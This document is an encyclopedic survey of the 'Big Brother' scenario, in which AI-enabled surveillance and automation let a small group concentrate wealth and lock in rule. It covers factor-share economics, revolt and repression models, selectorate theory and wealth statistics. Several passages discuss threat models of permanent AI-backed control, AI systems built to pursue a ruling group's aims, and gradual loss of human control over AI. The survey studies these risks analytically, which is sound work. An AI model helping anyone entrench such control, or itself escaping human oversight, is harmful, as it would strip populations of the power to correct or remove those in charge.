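# The "Big Brother" scenario: AI, state control and the concentration of wealth

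## The scenario and the terms it depends on

The "Big Brother" scenario is a possible future in which a small ruling group uses artificial intelligence (AI) and networked devices to monitor and control the whole population. The name comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which Big Brother is the face of an all-seeing dictatorship. In the present-day version, machines also take over much of the work that people now do, and the income from that work goes to whoever owns the machines. The growing gap in wealth gives a few people the means to control the rest and less need for their cooperation. The ruling group could be officials, owners of capital (productive property such as factories, data centres and company shares), or people who are both.

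Discussions of the scenario tend to run together five claims:

1. Most of the value that AI creates goes to a small number of owners.
2. Those owners come to need other people's work, taxes and military service less than they do now.
3. AI makes it cheap to watch people and to coerce them.
4. A small group can therefore rule against the wishes of the majority.
5. That rule lasts.

Political scientists call the coercion on this list "repression", meaning the use of threats, punishment or force to stop people from opposing those in power. Writers on AI risk call the lasting outcome "lock-in", meaning a state of affairs so well protected that nobody can realistically change it.

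A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Shareholders might collect nearly all the profit from AI in a country whose voters then tax most of it away. A police state might watch its citizens cheaply and still need them to dig coal and staff hospitals. If each of the five claims had a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be about 3% (0.5⁵). The 50% figure is only an illustration, and 3% is too low if a small group can rule against the majority while still depending on its work, as many dictatorships have done.

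The scenario differs from an ordinary fear of dictatorship because rulers stop needing the people they rule. Turchin illustrates this with horses in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*. Citing the economist Wassily Leontief, Turchin notes that the horse population of the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, as cars and tractors took over the work. Horses were strong but had no social power, so their owners alone decided what happened to them. Turchin rightly calls the case extreme. People vote, own property and form organisations, and they do not lose those powers as soon as a machine can do their job. It is harder to say how much of that power would survive a long period in which few people's work was worth paying for.

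### Wealth, income and related terms

The economic claims use several quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | What a person owns minus debts | A family with a $400,000 house, a $300,000 mortgage and nothing else has $100,000 |
| Income | What comes in over a period, from work or from property | A nurse earns $60,000 a year; a landlord collects $60,000 a year in rent |
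| Consumption | What a person spends on goods and services | The nurse spends $45,000 a year on housing, food and travel |
| Top share | The percentage of all wealth or income that goes to a stated top fraction of people | In a town of 100 people who own $10 million between them, the richest one owns $3 million, so the top 1% share of wealth is 30% |
| Within-country inequality | Gaps among people in the same country | A banker and a street vendor in São Paulo |
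| Between-country inequality | Gaps between the average levels of different countries | Average income in Norway against average income in Malawi |
| Labour share | The part of national income that pays for work; the rest, the capital share, goes to owners | Workers receive $60 billion of a national income of $100 billion, a labour share of 60% |
| Autocracy | Rule by a person or group that voters cannot remove in a fair election | North Korea, which holds elections that the ruling party cannot lose |

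Consumption and wealth can move in different directions. A person may live comfortably on a state payment and own nothing, while control of AI systems comes from ownership or from political power over the owners. Cheaper goods for everyone would therefore be welcome but would not determine who controls AI. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, consider it plausible that growth from AI will reduce poverty significantly, since poverty has fallen with growth in developing countries. But they found it hard to locate any literature on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way.

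The labour share is the closest thing to a measure of how much owners still need workers, but it is rough. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, so the labour share can hold steady while the share of income going to the people with the highest incomes rises. Pay also reflects the price of work rather than the damage done when the work stops. Refuse collectors receive a tiny part of national income, but residents notice within days when they strike.

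Gaps within a country bear most directly on who governs it, while gaps between countries raise a separate worry that a few states will dominate the others. Clarke and Whittlestone expect richer countries, which can invest more in AI, to benefit sooner than developing ones and perhaps pull further ahead.

### What Orwell's novel contributes

Orwell's main invention is the telescreen, a metal plaque on the wall that transmits and receives at the same time. It picks up anything in its view and any sound above a very low whisper. Its owner can turn the volume down but cannot shut it off. Winston Smith, the main character, cannot tell when the Thought Police, the novel's secret police, are watching. How often they connect to any one screen is "guesswork", so people behave as if they were always there.

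Even light surveillance is a strong deterrent under these conditions, because deterrence depends roughly on the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment. When Winston starts a diary, the likely penalty is death, or at least twenty-five years in a forced-labour camp. Even with the milder penalty, a 1% chance of detection on any evening means an average of three months in the camp for each evening's writing. Oceania, the state in the novel, no longer has any laws, so no law forbids the diary and nobody can work out what is safe.

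Orwell also ties control to poverty. The lift in Winston's building seldom works, the electricity is off during the day, and razor blades are scarce. According to a forbidden book that Winston reads, the shortages are deliberate. The Party, which owns everything collectively, uses up the factories' output in permanent war because a comfortable and educated majority would soon see that the ruling minority served no purpose. In the AI version, rulers with automated factories and automated police would have less to fear from a comfortable majority, and they might find it convenient to pay to keep people comfortable.

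The larger difference is that the Party needs staff. People have to watch through the telescreens, a limit that the Stasi, the East German secret police, also faced. The Party also needs Winston to rewrite old newspapers and the working class, the "proles", to work in the factories. The proles are about 85% of the population, and most have no telescreen at home; the Party concentrates on watching its own members. The novel gives a detailed picture of deterrence that takes few resources and of lasting minority rule, but its rulers depend on other people's work. Byrne (2023), writing for Fox News, goes too far in crediting Orwell with foreseeing a government that has artificial intelligence. The closest things in the book are a dictation device and the Fiction Department's novel-writing machines, one of which needs a mechanic.

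### Two versions of the scenario

In Orwell's version the state takes control of capital, while in the other version owners of capital take control of the state. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat the two separately in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that AI could let an ever smaller group within a state collect and act on information about a whole population without enlisting millions of citizens as functionaries. Their passage on companies starts with the lobbying that firms already do to weaken laws that restrict them, and ends with corporations whose political influence drowns out citizens' voices.

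They also describe how the state version could arise through steps that each have a defensible purpose. A government that fears AI-assisted terrorism might put everyone under intense surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority. The result could still be a regime that nobody can remove.

A blog post, Inverted Passion's *Are we headed towards a stable dystopia?*, gives the plainest version of the owners' scenario. In it, the rich control the AI that does the economic work, so nobody else can climb by working. The masses receive a minimal basic income "in the name of morality", social mobility stops, and the existing order becomes fixed. According to the post, ordinary people still have power because they contribute labour and could physically rebel, but AI threatens both. The post equates this outcome with what recent writing on AI calls "gradual disempowerment" and "the intelligence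 curse". The second term is a play on the "resource curse", in which states that live off oil have little need of productive, tax-paying citizens.

The two versions need different evidence. If the danger is that owners capture the state, the distribution of AI profits comes first, and the political question is whether money buys policy. A state that seizes capital can begin with surveillance and a police force and acquire the companies later, so figures on who profits from AI today would give little warning of it. The remedies also conflict, because a government strong enough to tax or nationalise AI companies is a safeguard against rule by their owners but could also impose that kind of rule itself.

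### How the AI version developed

The phrase "Big Brother scenario" is a common borrowing from Orwell, and no single author seems to have introduced it. People have applied it to computer networks since at least about 2000, when Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* discussed the idea. The "global brain" is a theory that people, computers and the links between them are coming to work like one nervous system. The FAQ argues that such a network need not become a high-tech Big Brother, because the software that learns from users only has to know how often people go from one page to another, and each person's profile can stay on that person's own computer. It concedes that no standard for anonymous data existed and that many firms were already collecting information about their customers. It also argues that the wealthy would join first and the poor soon after, because internet technology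 was cheap and getting cheaper.

This optimism rested on an argument about information. In *The superorganism*, a March 2000 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that networks make organisations depend on one another, so that no single one can easily dominate. Heylighen added that totalitarian systems fail because they lack feedback. Soviet planners sent orders down but learned so little about their effects that they could not work out how many left shoes the population needed. The argument is strong when applied to the Soviet Union but weaker for a government with sensors in every street and pocket, because sensors provide the kind of feedback the planners lacked.

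By 2013 writers on connected devices were making that point. *Google as God?* (Helbing, 2013) opened with a remark by the CIA's chief technology officer that it was nearly possible "to compute on all human generated information". Helbing saw such ambitions as a dream of man-made omniscience. *Do We Need a Global Brain?* (Sliwa, 2013) discussed wireless networks that both sense and act, including medical devices that measure a patient's body and can intervene in it by remote control. Sliwa saw clear benefits for health care but also a serious risk of misuse by totalitarian governments.

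Cadell Last's *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (2017) added an economic forecast to the scenario. Last wrote that the years to about 2020–2025 could bring large-scale disruption of work and a further acceleration of income and wealth inequality, as robots, machine learning and the "Internet of Things" (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) spread together. The paper appeared in a journal issue on the global brain that Heylighen's *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (2017) introduces, so the warning about inequality came from the same circle that had expected the poor to catch up. The forecast period ended in 2025, so the forecast can now be checked against statistics on jobs and wealth.

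Last's remedy is meant to avoid both versions of the scenario. The P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons* reproduces a passage in which Last proposes an "automated commons" of machine networks for farming, energy, transport and other basic services. These networks would be open to everyone, and small elites could not own them. Last also rejects a centralised "Global State" as the way to run them. Last leaves mostly open who would manage the commons instead, but points to the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities govern shared resources.

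Other writers of the time were less sure which side technology would favour. Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, said communications technology can support a transition to democracy or reinforce an autocracy. They drew on a forecast by the US National Intelligence Council that governments would gain an unprecedented ability to monitor citizens, but that those refusing to open up would become unstable. The World Economic Forum, however, judged in its *Global Risks Report 2019* that "authoritarianism is easier in a world of total visibility and traceability", a judgement repeated in *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's social effects.

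Clarke and Whittlestone's survey of the literature describes the scenario in nearly its present form, as a "particularly extreme" case in which a relatively small group gains unprecedented power and uses it to subjugate the rest of the world for a long time. The gain could be sudden, if one group built far more capable AI than anyone else. They compare this to the Spanish conquest in the Americas, which they attribute at least in part to better technology, though the parallel is loose because disease and local allies also played a large part. The gain could also be gradual. If the labour share of income fell to near zero, people could no longer trade work for income, and the minority who own most of the capital and AI systems would control the future. To keep its power, the group could use AI to find and suppress opponents, or it could build its aims into AI systems that would keep pursuing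 them, whereas human successors change their minds.

A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues considered autonomous weapons alongside persuasion and surveillance, and argued that together they could allow small groups to "lock-in" their control over society, perhaps permanently. They note that advanced AI runs on data centres, computing power and large data sets, which a few actors already hold. They also note that dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the dictator's death, and that an AI system would not have such moments. They argue, with illustrations, for what AI could make possible, but do not estimate how likely it is.

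## Economic models of why rulers share income and power

Economists usually model the economic and political halves of the scenario separately. Some models explain how income divides between workers and owners, and therefore how automation could change the labour share. Others explain why rulers have sometimes given up part of their power.

### How automation could move income to owners

The usual tool for the first question is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Firms make output from capital (K) and labour (L), and a number s, the elasticity, measures how easily they can use one in place of the other. If each unit of capital and labour earns what one more unit would add to output, income divides as follows:

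capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

Here, a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital in production. When s is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the owners' share of income grows as capital per worker grows. When s is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the workers' share grows instead.

Suppose labour starts with two thirds of income, so that owners receive 50 cents for every dollar of wages. Capital per worker then rises 16-fold. If s is 2, the exponent is one half, and the ratio rises by a factor of 4 (the square root of 16). Owners now receive two dollars for every dollar of wages, and labour's share has fallen to one third. Other values of s give very different results from the same rise in capital, with the number of workers unchanged:

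| s | Labour's share afterwards | Wages, relative to before | Owners' total income, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 2.1 times | 0.13 times |
| 1 | 67% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 33% | 2 times | 8 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 11% | Unchanged | 16 times |

Workers do not become poorer in any of these cases. With s at 2, workers' wages double, though workers fall far behind the owners. Wages can fall if automation raises a instead. Suppose K/L stays at 1 while new machines take over tasks and lift a from one third to two thirds. Labour's share again drops to one third, but output has not grown, so wages halve. Real automation would probably combine the two, since firms install machines to cut costs and lower costs raise output. The labour share alone therefore cannot show whether workers are getting richer or poorer.

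A lower labour share concentrates wealth only if a few people own most of the capital. If every household owned an equal share of capital, households would get more of their income from capital, but the gaps between them would not widen. Suppose instead that the richest 1% own 54% of capital and, for simplicity, earn only 1% of wages. If labour's share of income falls from two thirds to one third, the richest 1%'s share rises from 19% to 36%. The 54% figure comes from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which gives it as the richest 1%'s share of the public stock that American households owned in 2023. Trammell and Patel also note that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making or running robots.

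The title of their essay refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to swing them, so when the rich accumulated cap, they drove down its return and drove up wages. The first row of the table is an extreme case of this, in which owners as a group lose 87% of their income by accumulating. If robots can supply the labor as well, accumulation no longer has this effect, and the people who start richest, save most and have access to the best private investments pull away from everyone else, with no obvious stopping point.

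Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) get a similar effect in *Uneven Growth* without assuming that machines can do everything. In their model, automation raises the return on wealth, so existing fortunes grow faster, while wages at the bottom can stagnate. They found that automation can account for part of the observed rise in income and wealth inequality, but that much of the rise must have other causes.

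Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, distinguish two ways that new technology affects the distribution of income. Innovators earn a surplus, usually larger than the cost of their innovation, and the technology changes what employers will pay for different kinds of work. To model the second effect, they assume a machine that substitutes perfectly for a worker. At first, each added machine moves some income from workers to the owners of traditional capital, because labour has become more plentiful relative to that capital. In the long run, firms can make as much machine labour as they like, so growth depends on whatever they cannot make more of, such as land, and its owners collect the gains.

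Korinek and Stiglitz conclude from this that a government could tax something in fixed supply and leave everybody better off, because the tax would not reduce the supply. Trammell and Patel are less hopeful, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and a tax on them could not raise more than that. Both pairs still think that redistribution is economically possible. Korinek and Stiglitz set aside whether anyone with power would choose it, remarking that the politics may be even more difficult.

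### Objections to a falling labour share

Most estimates put s below 1, the range in which more capital helps workers. Trammell and Patel rely on this when they argue against Piketty. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding that capital does not easily replace labour was very robust for the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. But the studies end in 2017 and cover machines that needed people to run and repair them, such as tractors and office computers, so they are weak evidence about systems that can also do the operator's job.

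Another objection is that automation creates new tasks. Few people in 1950 could have described the work of a web designer. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that every earlier wave of automation left large areas of work that only people could do, but they doubt that this will continue as AI approaches general human ability. A displaced worker needs a new task that the machine cannot also learn. Even then, some demand for people would remain, since spectators may still prefer human athletes. Trammell and Patel reply that such jobs sustain the labour share only if customers shift more of their spending towards them as machine-made alternatives get cheaper. That could happen, and labour's share could even rise if some important service still depends on people while everything else becomes cheap.

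Competition may also pass the gains to buyers. Trammell and Patel concede in a footnote that most of the growth from railways went to people who shipped and bought goods, and little of it to the railways' engineers or owners. If several companies sell similar AI systems, prices should fall towards cost, which removes much of the innovators' surplus. Owners of the data centres and robots would still earn an ordinary return, which is what the factor-share model describes. Company accounts can show how much surplus AI firms keep now, but they provide little evidence about who will own the capital that those firms' customers use.

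Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to the argument's end point, where owners receive all income. An economy in which their share rises from 30% to 70% is very different from one in which it reaches 100%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3% a year, every additional machine must return 33% a year, however many already exist.

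This is a serious problem for the claim that labour's share will fall to zero, but a much smaller one for the Big Brother scenario, because a ruling group would not need all the income. Albrecht accepts that the owners' share could plausibly settle at 70% or 80%, and a minority with that much could pay for a great deal of control.

Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt the workers it is meant to help. If the tax pushes returns below what savers require, they will save less, so there will be fewer machines and lower wages. This argument matters less once few people earn much from work, because the tax would then have little wage income to reduce. It would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel admit.

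All of these calculations assume that the economy continues under familiar rules. *Dos Capital*, thezvi's blog post responding to Trammell and Patel, lists assumptions behind their forecast, including an implicit one that the universe continues to support humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) would place the factor-share models under the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many or most tasks but people remain in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Under the other two doctrines, either the first group to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else, or humanity loses control of the AI, and income from capital would not determine who rules in either case.

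### When revolt pays

Even when a rich minority in control of the government can afford to pay compensation, it needs a reason to do so. The best-known model of such reasons comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. *Our Argument* (2006), a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, distinguishes two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from institutions, such as the right to vote. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force. People without votes may still have de facto power, because they are numerous and can riot, strike or rebel.

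Acemoglu (2026) works through a simple version in the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. A rich minority takes a share T of national income (θ in the slides) and the majority gets the rest. If the majority revolts, it always wins, but the fighting permanently destroys a share M (μ in the slides) of the economy's productive capacity. The rebels then divide everything that is left, and the rich get nothing. The majority has 1 − T of the original income before a revolt and 1 − M afterwards, so it gains from revolting when T is greater than M.

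If the rich receive $80 billion of a country's $100 billion income, a revolt that destroys half the economy would still raise the majority's income from $20 billion to $50 billion. The rich therefore have to offer something to prevent it. If they took only $40 billion, a revolt would cut the majority's income from $60 billion to $50 billion, so the majority would stay quiet and the rich would not have to concede anything.

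Revolts that always succeed are a poor fit for a scenario about surveillance. As an illustration that goes beyond Acemoglu's model, let p be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and suppose that failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolt then pays when

p × (1 − M) > 1 − T

With M at 0.5 and the rich taking 80% of income (T = 0.8), revolt is worthwhile for the majority if its chance of success is above 40%. If the rich take 95%, a chance above 10% is enough. Growing inequality makes revolt more attractive because the majority has less to lose and more to win. A ruling group that raised its share from 80% to 95% would have to cut the rebels' chances from 40% to 10% to stay as safe as before. The scenario therefore requires control to improve faster than inequality grows. If better control cut p to 1%, rulers could take up to 99.5% of income before revolt became worthwhile.

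The calculation exaggerates people's willingness to rebel because it treats a safe $20,000 a year as equal to a 40% chance of $50,000 and a 60% chance of nothing. Most people would keep the $20,000, especially if "nothing" meant prison or death. This is why a basic income could be cheap insurance against revolt. Its total cost would be tiny compared with the output of an automated economy, but each recipient would have something to lose.

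Revolts also face a coordination problem, because each person who joins takes a personal risk while the benefits go to everyone, including people who stay at home. Acemoglu's model avoids this problem by assuming that the rebels share the gains among themselves. In the model, M also varies from year to year to represent how well people can organise. In most years M is 1, so a revolt would destroy everything and nobody attempts one. Surveillance that stopped opponents from finding each other would leave fewer years in which people might revolt, even if it did not weaken a crowd once it had formed.

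AI's effect on M itself is uncertain. Rebels who captured a working automated economy might lose very little output, which would make revolt more tempting. But owners might be able to disable the machines remotely, leaving the rebels with only their scrap value.

### Promises, votes and repression

A rich elite that fears a revolt can pay people not to revolt, but it may stop paying once the threat has passed. Suppose the threat recurs in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 95% of this year's. In Acemoglu's model, payments that the elite makes only in threatening years are then worth 14.5% as much as the same payment every year. If that is too little to prevent a revolt, the elite needs a way to commit itself to paying even when there is no threat.

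Extending the vote is one such way, because it gives the majority a say over taxes even when there is no unrest. Before the Reform Act of 1832, fewer than 10% of British adults could vote, and Parliament extended the franchise in stages over the following century. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that democratisation in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden was largely a response to the threat of revolution and unrest. They add that the rich may later want to take the concession back. Argentina made universal male suffrage effective in 1912, and coups then overthrew its democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Coups are more likely in unequal countries because the majority there votes for higher taxes, which gives the rich more to gain from a coup.

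In the model, a constant threat from the public can produce less democracy than an occasional one. An elite under constant pressure has to keep paying, so people can believe its promises. When people expect to lose their power, they have reason to demand something permanent. On this account, people who fear that AI will weaken their bargaining position would do better to secure legal rights and ownership while strikes and votes still give them leverage.

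The elite's remaining choice is repression, which matters most for this scenario. Suppose the rich are a tenth of the population, receive 80% of income, and would need a 20% tax to buy off everyone else. The model pays the same amount to every person, so the rich get some of the money back, and their net loss is 17.5% of their income, ignoring the waste that taxes cause. They will prefer repression if it costs them less than that. Cheaper surveillance and policing therefore make repression more likely, even if the elite is no crueller than before.

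Greater inequality has the same effect, because democracy would cost the rich more. In the model, democracy therefore arises only at middling levels of inequality. In a fairly equal society the majority has no reason to revolt, and in a very unequal one the rich would rather pay for police. Inequality gives the majority more reason to revolt, as the revolt condition implies, but it also gives the rich more reason to repress it, and the cost of repression determines which effect is stronger. The statistical evidence is mixed on how well this pattern fits real countries.

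*Political transition in a small open economy*, a model of the end of apartheid in South Africa, found that a credible threat to move money abroad can make elites more willing to accept democracy, because voters will hold taxes down to keep the money at home. Trammell and Patel expect automated capital to be far more mobile than today's, since a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce. Elites might then readily tolerate elections but give up very little of their wealth as a result.

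The owners might also win the elections. In another model in Acemoglu's slides, a small landed elite spends money on influence, while the majority's power comes from its numbers and, in a democracy, its votes. When the country becomes democratic, the elite spends more, and in the basic version this exactly cancels the majority's advantage from voting. A smaller elite does better because each member has a larger stake and is less tempted to leave the spending to others. Exact cancellation depends on special assumptions, and it fails if democracy limits what money can buy. But the model shows how owners could govern without abolishing democratic institutions, and how a technology that made influence cheaper would help them.

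*Polarization by Design* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in a formal model. An elite needs majority approval for its policies, does not know which policies it will want in future, and can pay to change public opinion. It has an incentive to keep the public divided, because persuading a few per cent of people to switch reverses a 51% majority, while an 80% majority would take far more work to undo. By making persuasion cheaper, AI brings about this division sooner. Competition between elites can reverse the incentive, because the group in charge may prefer a united public that its rivals cannot easily win over. The paper does not test the model against data. The model also assumes that rulers still need a majority, so it describes how owners might behave on the way to the Big Brother scenario rather than under it.

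### What rulers need people for

In the revolt model, the majority matters mainly because it can do damage. Rulers also need people's help, and selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from that need. The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader must have. A leader with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 people can give each of them $1 million. If the coalition has 10 million members, the same money comes to $100 each, and it makes more sense to build roads and schools that everyone can use. In this theory, democracies treat their citizens better because their leaders need the support of too many people to bribe them all.

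AI could shrink the coalition a dictator depends on. Dictators today have to keep thousands of officers, officials and managers loyal, and machines could take over much of those people's work. Dictators would still need people to maintain and direct the machines, and these people might be harder to replace than officers. A coalition of twenty indispensable engineers could demand enormous rewards. Selectorate theory thus predicts that fewer people would share power, but it is less clear that the ruler would be safe.

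Rulers also depend on guard labour, which is the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev's term for people whose work is to protect property and enforce obedience, including police officers, soldiers, prison guards and workplace supervisors. Guards cost money, and they have relatives among the people they guard. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits that this dependence places on a government. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits if they stayed loyal to the government.

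Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from guards to almost everything that citizens do. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and judges, and most laws work because people comply voluntarily. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed governments to educate people and extend political rights. They give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocracies' investments in schooling and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. Citizens influence the state through elections, but also, less visibly and possibly more importantly, through its need for their cooperation.

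In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the effects of AI to the resource curse in "rentier states", whose governments live on oil income and can use it to keep the army and leading families loyal. If companies and governments earn their income from AI rather than from people, they lose their reason to invest in people's skills, health and goodwill. This could happen without any ruler wanting it. A finance minister choosing between a power station for a data centre and a new university would find that the power station brings in more revenue.

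*Gradual Disempowerment* also differs from the Big Brother scenario in that its process does not require a ruling group. Each company or ministry hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and eventually even the people nominally in charge may be unable to understand or change what the systems are doing. A dictator who relied on AI for information, policing and administration could lose control in the same way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is fair, though recent progress has been fast enough that the assumption needs less defending than it did.

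### Rich states that do not need their citizens' taxes

Some countries have remained democracies despite large incomes from oil or diamonds. Norway was an established democracy when companies discovered its large North Sea fields from 1969 onwards. It puts the state's oil income into a public investment fund, spends only a small percentage of the fund each year, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Canada and Britain also remained democracies after finding oil. Botswana depends on diamonds but has held elections since independence in 1966, and its ruling party handed over power after losing in 2024. The usual explanation is that countries could keep control of the money if they had working courts, parliaments and elections before it arrived. If so, established democracies should resist the intelligence curse better than the oil analogy suggests.

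Norway is less reassuring than it looks, however, because most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and the state could not function without their labour and taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from something other than its citizens' work, but not whether one would survive if that work were worth almost nothing.

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf may be a closer comparison. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous services and public jobs but little say in government, which resembles the comfortable version of the scenario. Foreigners do most of the work in both countries. The economies could not run without them, but they have fewer rights than citizens because an employer can replace any one of them and the state can deport them.

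The migrants' position exposes a weakness in the argument from dependence. Being needed has often failed to protect people, and sometimes it was the reason for their oppression. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved. In Acemoglu's model of the landed elite, landowners pay for political influence because they earn more when they can repress labour. An elite with robots would have no such motive. Being needed has helped workers when they could also withhold their work, through unions, scarce skills or the freedom to leave. AI threatens that ability before it makes human work worthless, possibly long before.

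Trammell and Patel doubt that political power has to rest on useful work. A group can have power because production depends on it or because it can cause destruction, and they think the second kind could stay widespread in an automated economy. They draw a comparison with exercise, which people used to get from their jobs and now go to the gym for. A society could likewise deliberately maintain a balance of power that used to arise from work. They do not say what the political equivalent of the gym would be, beyond suggesting that it should give people enough power to demand a say but not enough to cripple the world.

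In a comment beneath Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing. Engineered diseases, their example of destructive power, kill people but leave data centres running, so they threaten a state less as it comes to rely on machines. And if ordinary people really could cause that much damage, the state would have a strong reason to watch them more closely or restrict their freedom. The objection is persuasive about violence but less so about votes, courts and property, which do not depend on frightening anyone from day to day, although they do depend on officials and armed forces respecting them.

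The form of redistribution therefore matters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens live on payments from the state, the state gains economic leverage over them while they lose their leverage over the state. Trammell and Patel argue that a tax on consumption could even out what people spend, but only spreading the ownership of capital would also spread the power that comes with it. A person who owns shares in the machines has an income that does not depend on the government's annual budget, as long as the government continues to respect their ownership.

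## Statistics on wealth and income within and between countries

If power in an automated economy goes to whoever owns the machines, that economy will start from today's distribution of wealth. Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *World Inequality Report 2026* that the richest 10% of adults own three quarters of the world's household wealth and the poorest half own 2%. They combine tax records, household surveys, national accounts and lists of the very rich. They convert most figures at purchasing power parity (PPP), an exchange rate that adjusts for differences in local prices.

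| Group of adults | Number of people | Share of household wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50% | 2.8 billion | 2% | €6,500 |
| Richest 10% | 556 million | 75% | €1 million |
| Richest 1% | 56 million | 37% | About €5 million |
| Richest 0.001% | 56,000 | 6.1% | Nearly €1 billion |
| Richest 56 people | 56 | About 0.4% | €53 billion |

(The average for the richest 1% and the share of the richest 56 people follow from the other figures.)

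An adult needs about €266,000 in wealth, after debts, to be in the richest 10% worldwide, so that group includes many ordinary homeowners in rich countries. The scenario concerns a far smaller group. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, owned 3.8% of the world's wealth in 1995 and 6.1% in 2025. Their 2025 share was about three times that of the poorest half of humanity.

### How fast the largest fortunes have grown

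Between 1995 and 2025 the largest fortunes grew by about 8% a year after inflation, which Gómez-Carrera and colleagues describe as nearly twice the rate for the poorest half. If the poorest half's wealth grows by 4% a year, the ratio between a large fortune and a small one rises by 3.8% a year (1.08/1.04) and doubles in about 18 years. Their more detailed figure for the poorest half is 3.4%, which shortens the doubling time to 16 years. At 8%, a fortune of €53 billion grows by €4.2 billion in a year, while wealth of €6,500 grows by €221 at 3.4%.

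The share of wealth held by the richest 0.001% has grown much more slowly than that. It rose by about 60% in thirty years, a pace at which it would double in 44 years. This is partly because a share measures the group's wealth against everyone's. The poorest half own so little that their growth rate hardly affects the total, and most of the remaining wealth belongs to people between the two extremes, whose houses and pension funds have also gained value.

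Growth near 8% a year also applies only to the extreme top, not to the whole richest 0.001%. Zucman (2026) finds that wealth grew 7.5% a year for the richest 0.0001%, about 3,000 households, while average wealth per adult has grown 2.5% a year since 1987. If the richest 0.001% had gained 8% a year against that average, their share of wealth would have risen from 3.8% to about 18%. It rose to 6.1%, which required growth of only about 4% a year.

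These growth rates also compare ranks rather than people. The richest 56 adults of 2025 are not the same group as the richest 56 of 1995, and some of them had very little in 1995. The rates therefore do not show whether newcomers can still join the richest group. A ruling group that is open to newcomers is less like the one in the scenario than a closed group is.

The rise is steeper when measured against income. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Taxation of Multi-Millionaires*, a chapter of the *World Inequality Report*, the wealth of the richest 0.001% went from 12% of the world's annual income in 1995 to 33% in 2025. The ratio nearly tripled because wealth of every kind grew faster than income. This is probably the better measure for questions of power, since it indicates how much of other people's work a fortune could hire. These people, about 60,000 in all, have enough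 wealth on paper to buy a third of everything the world produces in a year, but they would have to sell their shares first, and selling on that scale would push the price down.

### Wealth within countries

Gómez-Carrera and colleagues estimate that the richest 10% of adults in the United States hold 70% of household wealth, the richest 1% hold 35%, and the poorest half hold 1%. The Federal Reserve, which counts households rather than adults, estimates that the richest 1% held about 32% in the third quarter of 2025. This was the highest share since the series began in 1989, when it was about 23%. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2025* estimated average American wealth at about $620,000 per adult and the median (the amount that half of adults exceed) at about $124,000. The average is five times the median because a few very large fortunes raise it.

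Broad measures of inequality can miss changes at the very top, as in Britain. The richest 10% of Britons receive 16.6 times the average income of the poorest half, down from 18.1 times in 2014, and Gómez-Carrera and colleagues call British inequality moderate and relatively stable. But Tippet and Zucman (2026), in *Taxing Extreme Wealth in the United Kingdom*, found that the wealth of the richest 300 households rose from about 5% of GDP in 1989 to 16%. Three hundred households are too few to noticeably change a figure for a tenth of the population. Some of their gain reflects a general rise in share and property prices relative to GDP, which also helped other owners.

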